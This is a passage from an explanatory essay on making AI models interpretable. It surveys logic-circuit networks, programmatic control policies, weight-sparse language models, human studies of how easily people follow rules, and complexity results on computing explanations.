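On these small photographs, a discrete model can be nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, but it is no easier to read, because even the eight-layer version contains about 29 million learned bits. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) aims for circuits that people can interpret. It replaces parts of a trained network with logic, starting at the output and letting the rest of the network adapt after each replacement.

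Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on images and that readability is harder to define for them. She argues that engineers can still build some forms of readability into a network without losing accuracy. For instance, a network might explain its output by showing which parts of a training photograph resemble the new one. A user can judge this comparison but can't calculate it by hand.

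### Readable programs for control

A controller repeatedly reads numbers such as speed and position, then chooses an action. Neural networks can learn to do this by trial and error, and since 2018 researchers have tried to turn the learned behaviour into programs.

VIPER, by Osbert Bastani and colleagues, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. The network estimates how much future reward, Q(s, a), each action a will bring in situation s. VIPER gives a situation more weight in training when the choice matters more:

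weight(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The weight is 8 if one action is worth 10 and the other 2, but only 0.1 if they are worth 10 and 9.9, because the wrong choice then makes little difference. VIPER then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and trains a new tree on those actions.

The trees performed as well as the original networks on a version of the video game Pong, a simpler game based on Pong, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers also proved that the tree for the simpler game never loses. But none of these trees had to interpret an image, because their inputs were already quantities such as the ball's position.

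In the same year, Abhinav Verma and colleagues introduced programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, or PIRL. A person specifies the general form of the program, and the system searches for a version that behaves like a trained network. They tested it in a car racing simulator. One learned program sets a higher target engine speed when the car is very close to the middle of the track and a lower one otherwise. The programs drove more slowly but more smoothly than the networks, and they performed better on tracks not used in training.

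Later methods were designed to reduce the loss from copying. PROPEL (2019) alternates between improving a policy with gradient descent and finding the program closest to it. SYMPOL (2024) trains a decision tree directly, so there is no network to copy.

The programs' advantage on unseen tracks may have had little to do with their being programs. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, a 2025 position paper, re-examined four earlier studies. Neural networks handled new situations as well as programs did once researchers gave them the same few inputs as the programs or rewarded more cautious behaviour, such as driving slowly.

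Reading a controller can still reveal mistakes that its score doesn't show. In 2024, Quentin Delfosse and colleagues built game-playing agents that base their decisions on named objects and relations. They found that an agent playing Pong relied on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The opponent follows the ball, so this works well until the opponent behaves differently.

### Sparse language models

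Language models pose the largest problem because they have billions of weights and no agreed list of concepts. One approach is to keep the neural network but remove most of its connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

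They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. Each part consists of nodes, which are roughly individual neurons or channels, and edges, which are the non-zero weights between them. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

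1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the end of the text.
3. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The researchers also predicted a mistake from a circuit. To determine whether a list should close with one bracket or two, the model calculates the proportion of opening brackets in the text so far. Other symbols lower this proportion in a long list, so the researchers expected the model to treat a long nested list as a simple one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

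This circuit doesn't reduce to true-or-false facts, because the size of the average carries information about how deeply the list is nested. To write the circuit as a logical rule, someone would have to choose a threshold.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. They see a lot of room for improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. If the total number of weights is fixed, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights was both easier to read and better at predicting text, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

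Interpreting a circuit also takes time. The researchers examined three in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights instead of whole circuits, and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

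### How many rules can people follow?

Whether a model is readable depends partly on the reader. Rudin cites the common estimate that people can keep seven things in mind at once, give or take two. Experiments suggest that the number of rules is only part of what makes a model hard to read.

In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues asked 51 students to answer questions using decision tables, trees and rules of different sizes. With larger models, the students made more mistakes, took longer and felt less confident. They did best with tables, which suggests that layout matters as well as size.

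Isaac Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. Participants used sets of rules to work out a model's answer, check a suggested answer, or decide whether a change to the case would alter the answer. The rules were about the meals or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

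Longer rule sets took people more time to use, but the largest delays came from new concepts, such as a term that one rule defines and another uses. The effects on accuracy were less clear. People were faster when the conditions appeared in full inside the rule than when they had a separate name. Invented predicates may therefore make a program shorter without making it quicker to use, which fits the weak evidence for them in the experiments on family relations.

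Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested what people gain from a readable model. Their 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a formula with either two or eight features. Some could see how the formula worked, and others saw only its prediction. People who could see how a two-feature formula worked were the best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, and people who could see how a formula worked were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted them.

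In 2020, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgments of how plausible different rules seemed. They found no strong preference for shorter rules, and in some domains people slightly preferred longer ones. But a rule that people find convincing may still be slow to apply.

### How hard is it to compute an explanation?

Another way to compare models is to ask how long a computer needs to answer questions about them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) calls one type of model more interpretable than another if such questions are easier to answer for it. Three of the questions are:

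- **Smallest change.** How few inputs would have to change to alter the answer?
- **Smallest reason.** What is the smallest set of input values that guarantees the answer, whatever the other inputs are?
- **Counting.** If we know only some of the inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give a positive answer?

Suppose a score gives five points for a fever, three for a cough and two for a rash, and a total of at least seven counts as positive. To find a smallest reason why a patient with all three symptoms is positive, we add the symptoms with the most points first and stop when the total reaches seven. A fever gives five points and a cough brings the total to eight, so these two symptoms guarantee a positive result. This method is fast even with thousands of inputs.

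Decision trees have no equally simple method for finding the smallest reason for an answer. The tests on the path to an answer always guarantee it, but some may be unnecessary. For example, a tree may test a patient's age first even though both branches then apply the same blood pressure test. Finding the smallest set of tests that guarantees the answer can require searching through many combinations.

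| Question | Decision tree | Weighted score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | fast | fast | hard |
| Smallest reason | hard | fast | hard |
| Counting | fast | hard | hard |

"Hard" means no known method is fast in every case. Neural networks do worst overall, but neither trees nor weighted scores do best on every question. A more detailed analysis suggests that networks with few layers are easier to explain than deeper ones.

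How hard an explanation is to compute also depends on the type of model and the type of explanation. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that a computer can quickly find several types of explanation for a combination of a few decision trees, but not for a combination of a few linear models. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that, for trees and neural networks, a smallest set of inputs that determines the model's prediction in every case is easier to find than a smallest set that determines it in one case.

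These results describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they don't rank individual models. A network with three weights is easier to explain than a tree with a million branches. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) accounts for size by measuring how many bits are needed to describe a model. For a tree with n nodes, the number of bits grows roughly as n log n, so a large enough tree loses its advantage. A fast computation also doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the result.

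### Would a much larger program still be readable?

Steven Byrnes's doubts about labelling a learned model of the whole world are part of a broader prediction that even readable programs will eventually become too large to understand. A model of the whole world would have to include things such as the fact that tyres are usually black, social conventions about clothing, and hunches about which inequality to try in a mathematical proof. He claims that any model simple enough for people to interpret is too simple for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person.

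Byrnes expects neural networks to be even harder to interpret than symbolic models, but he thinks comparing the two distracts people from the possibility that both will be unreadable.

Evans and colleagues, who built the Apperception Engine, also concede that learned programs become less readable when they are large and contain many invented predicates. But they maintain that even a large learned program is easier to understand than a large array of numbers. The logic circuits for images cast doubt on this as a general rule. They are also large learned programs in logic, and there is little reason to think that a person would find 61 million gates easier to follow than the weights of an ordinary network. The Apperception Engine's programs do have more structure, because their rules apply to objects of stated types and not to individual bits.

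The researcher who offered the Unity game engine as a counterexample also named Pixar's film-rendering software and a simulator of the global spread of epidemics. The same researcher conceded that such programs may be too complex for one person to understand fully. An engineer can still understand how one of them handles light or air travel without reading the rest of its code.

But the people who wrote these programs divided them into parts that others could maintain, and the same researcher acknowledged that automatic methods are only beginning to reproduce this skill. Nothing in an ordinary learning algorithm favors divisions that suit a human reader unless its designers reward them or build them in.

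HOUDINI, a system raised in the forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, searches for short programs that combine small neural networks, and saves the useful ones in a library. A reader can see how the networks fit together, but not what happens inside each one. One commenter replied that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but called the lack of research on the question a big mistake.

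Gao and colleagues leave open whether such a design is possible for the most capable systems. They hope that circuits in small sparse models will also appear in larger ones, which would tell researchers what to look for. But they say capable language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, a program that did the same tasks in the same way would have no simple description either.
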